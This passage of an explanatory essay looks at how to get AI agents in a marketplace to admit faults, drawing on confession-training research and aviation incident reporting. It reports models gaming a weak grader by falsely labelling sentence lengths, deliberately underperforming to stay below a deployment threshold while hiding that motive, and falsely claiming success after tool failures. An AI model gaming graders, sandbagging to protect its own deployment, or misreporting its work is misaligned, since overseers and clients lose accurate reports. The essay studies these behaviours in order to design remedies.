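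In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) used Holmstrom's career concerns framework to work out which rating would make a worker try hardest. That rating is a weighted sum of past results, but it differs from the best estimate of the worker's ability. They describe it as the sum of two parts, one reflecting the rater's beliefs and the other reflecting the worker's preferences. Under such a rating, working harder can lower some later ratings. For example, if a score rewarded improvement, good work this month could lower next month's score by making further improvement harder.

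This theory explains why a marketplace might choose not to publish its best guess about each agent. However, the theory is about maximizing effort, and if an agent can put that effort into appearances, a more motivating rating could also motivate more concealment. An operator worried about concealment would instead need to find the rating that minimizes an agent's gain from hiding a fault.

### Rewarding confessions separately

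Developers can also try to keep a model's reward from falling when it admits a failure during training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a request, the model received a second prompt to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it had followed each one, and mention any doubts. A separate reward model scored this confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession could change the reward for the original answer.

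In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in 20% of all cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of the missing confessions to real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

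OpenAI tested whether a model that learns to fool the grader of its answers also learns to fool the grader of its confessions. A weak model graded both. The task was to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader became worse at catching wrong answers. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

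Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewards to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then admit it. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of finding a real solution and a 50% chance of getting a fake one past the grader, so it does better to cheat. In the confession, it could lie again with a 50% chance of success, or point to the exact line where it cheated. The grader can easily check that line, so the truth is more likely to earn the reward. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they stole.

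The argument is weaker for faults that are hard to explain or check. If the grader would probably miss an omission but might misunderstand a complicated confession, a model does better by admitting something trivial and leaving out the serious fault. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might answer their questions honestly without revealing a problem they had not thought to ask about.

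In Barak and colleagues' later comparison of models before and after training, confession improved in most tests but seemed to get worse in one. In that test, the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases. Even so, the model left out its motive, which matters most for judging whether a model is protecting its chance of being used.

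A developer can also train a model to admit errors by using errors the developer already knows about. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a training set of 385 school-level questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model learns to reply honestly. Because the developer knows which answers are wrong, no grader has to guess whether an admission is honest. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions as they occur could strengthen an admission that still appeared sometimes in training, but could not bring back one that had disappeared.

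Some models will report a failure honestly if they have a clear place to do so. The sentence that Sethi and colleagues added nearly eliminated dishonest answers after tool failures, and it also worked unchanged in three other agent frameworks. None of the nine framework prompts they examined told an agent what to do when a tool failed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from 3,600 responses by six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. Models that followed a structured reporting policy falsely claimed success much less often and still gave useful answers. This remedy is the easiest to apply, but an agent that stands to gain from hiding a failure could file a false report.

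A marketplace could also undo confession training. The training keeps the confession separate from the reward, but a client who reads a confession may leave a bad rating or hire someone else. If agents lose work because they confess, selection could favor less candid ones, even if the training worked well.

### Protecting those who report errors

Aviation offers one way to separate reports from punishment after training. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. In response, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could punish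 them.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty for a person who filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and the person had no other violation in the previous five years, so pilots can't deliberately break a rule and avoid the penalty by reporting it.

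An agent marketplace could adopt error reporting like that used by pilots, but without the anonymity, because a client with missing records needs to know whose function lost them. The platform could require the agent to tell the client and repair the fault for free, and in return leave the fault out of the agent's score. Reports about AI agents could also be more valuable than reports from pilots, because thousands of copies of a model may be making the same mistake.

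The protection has to be strong enough that admitting a fault costs an agent less than staying silent. If an agent has a 10% chance of being exposed and would then lose 45 credits, silence costs it 4.5 credits on average. The platform can lower the cost of admitting a fault, inspect more old work, or penalize concealment. But an agent can avoid a penalty for concealment by never checking its old work for faults. If the protection is generous, an agent could also save money by skipping its tests, waiting to see what breaks, and then reporting it without penalty. Logs of which tests the agent ran would help the platform tell carelessness from bad luck.

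Nobody appears to have tested protected reporting in a market of AI agents, though a small version would be easy to introduce. EvoMap could waive its extra penalty for revoked work when an agent withdraws its own work. The coding agent's score would then fall from 66 to about 65.2 instead of 64.3, and the agent could admit the fault without losing access to the larger bounties.
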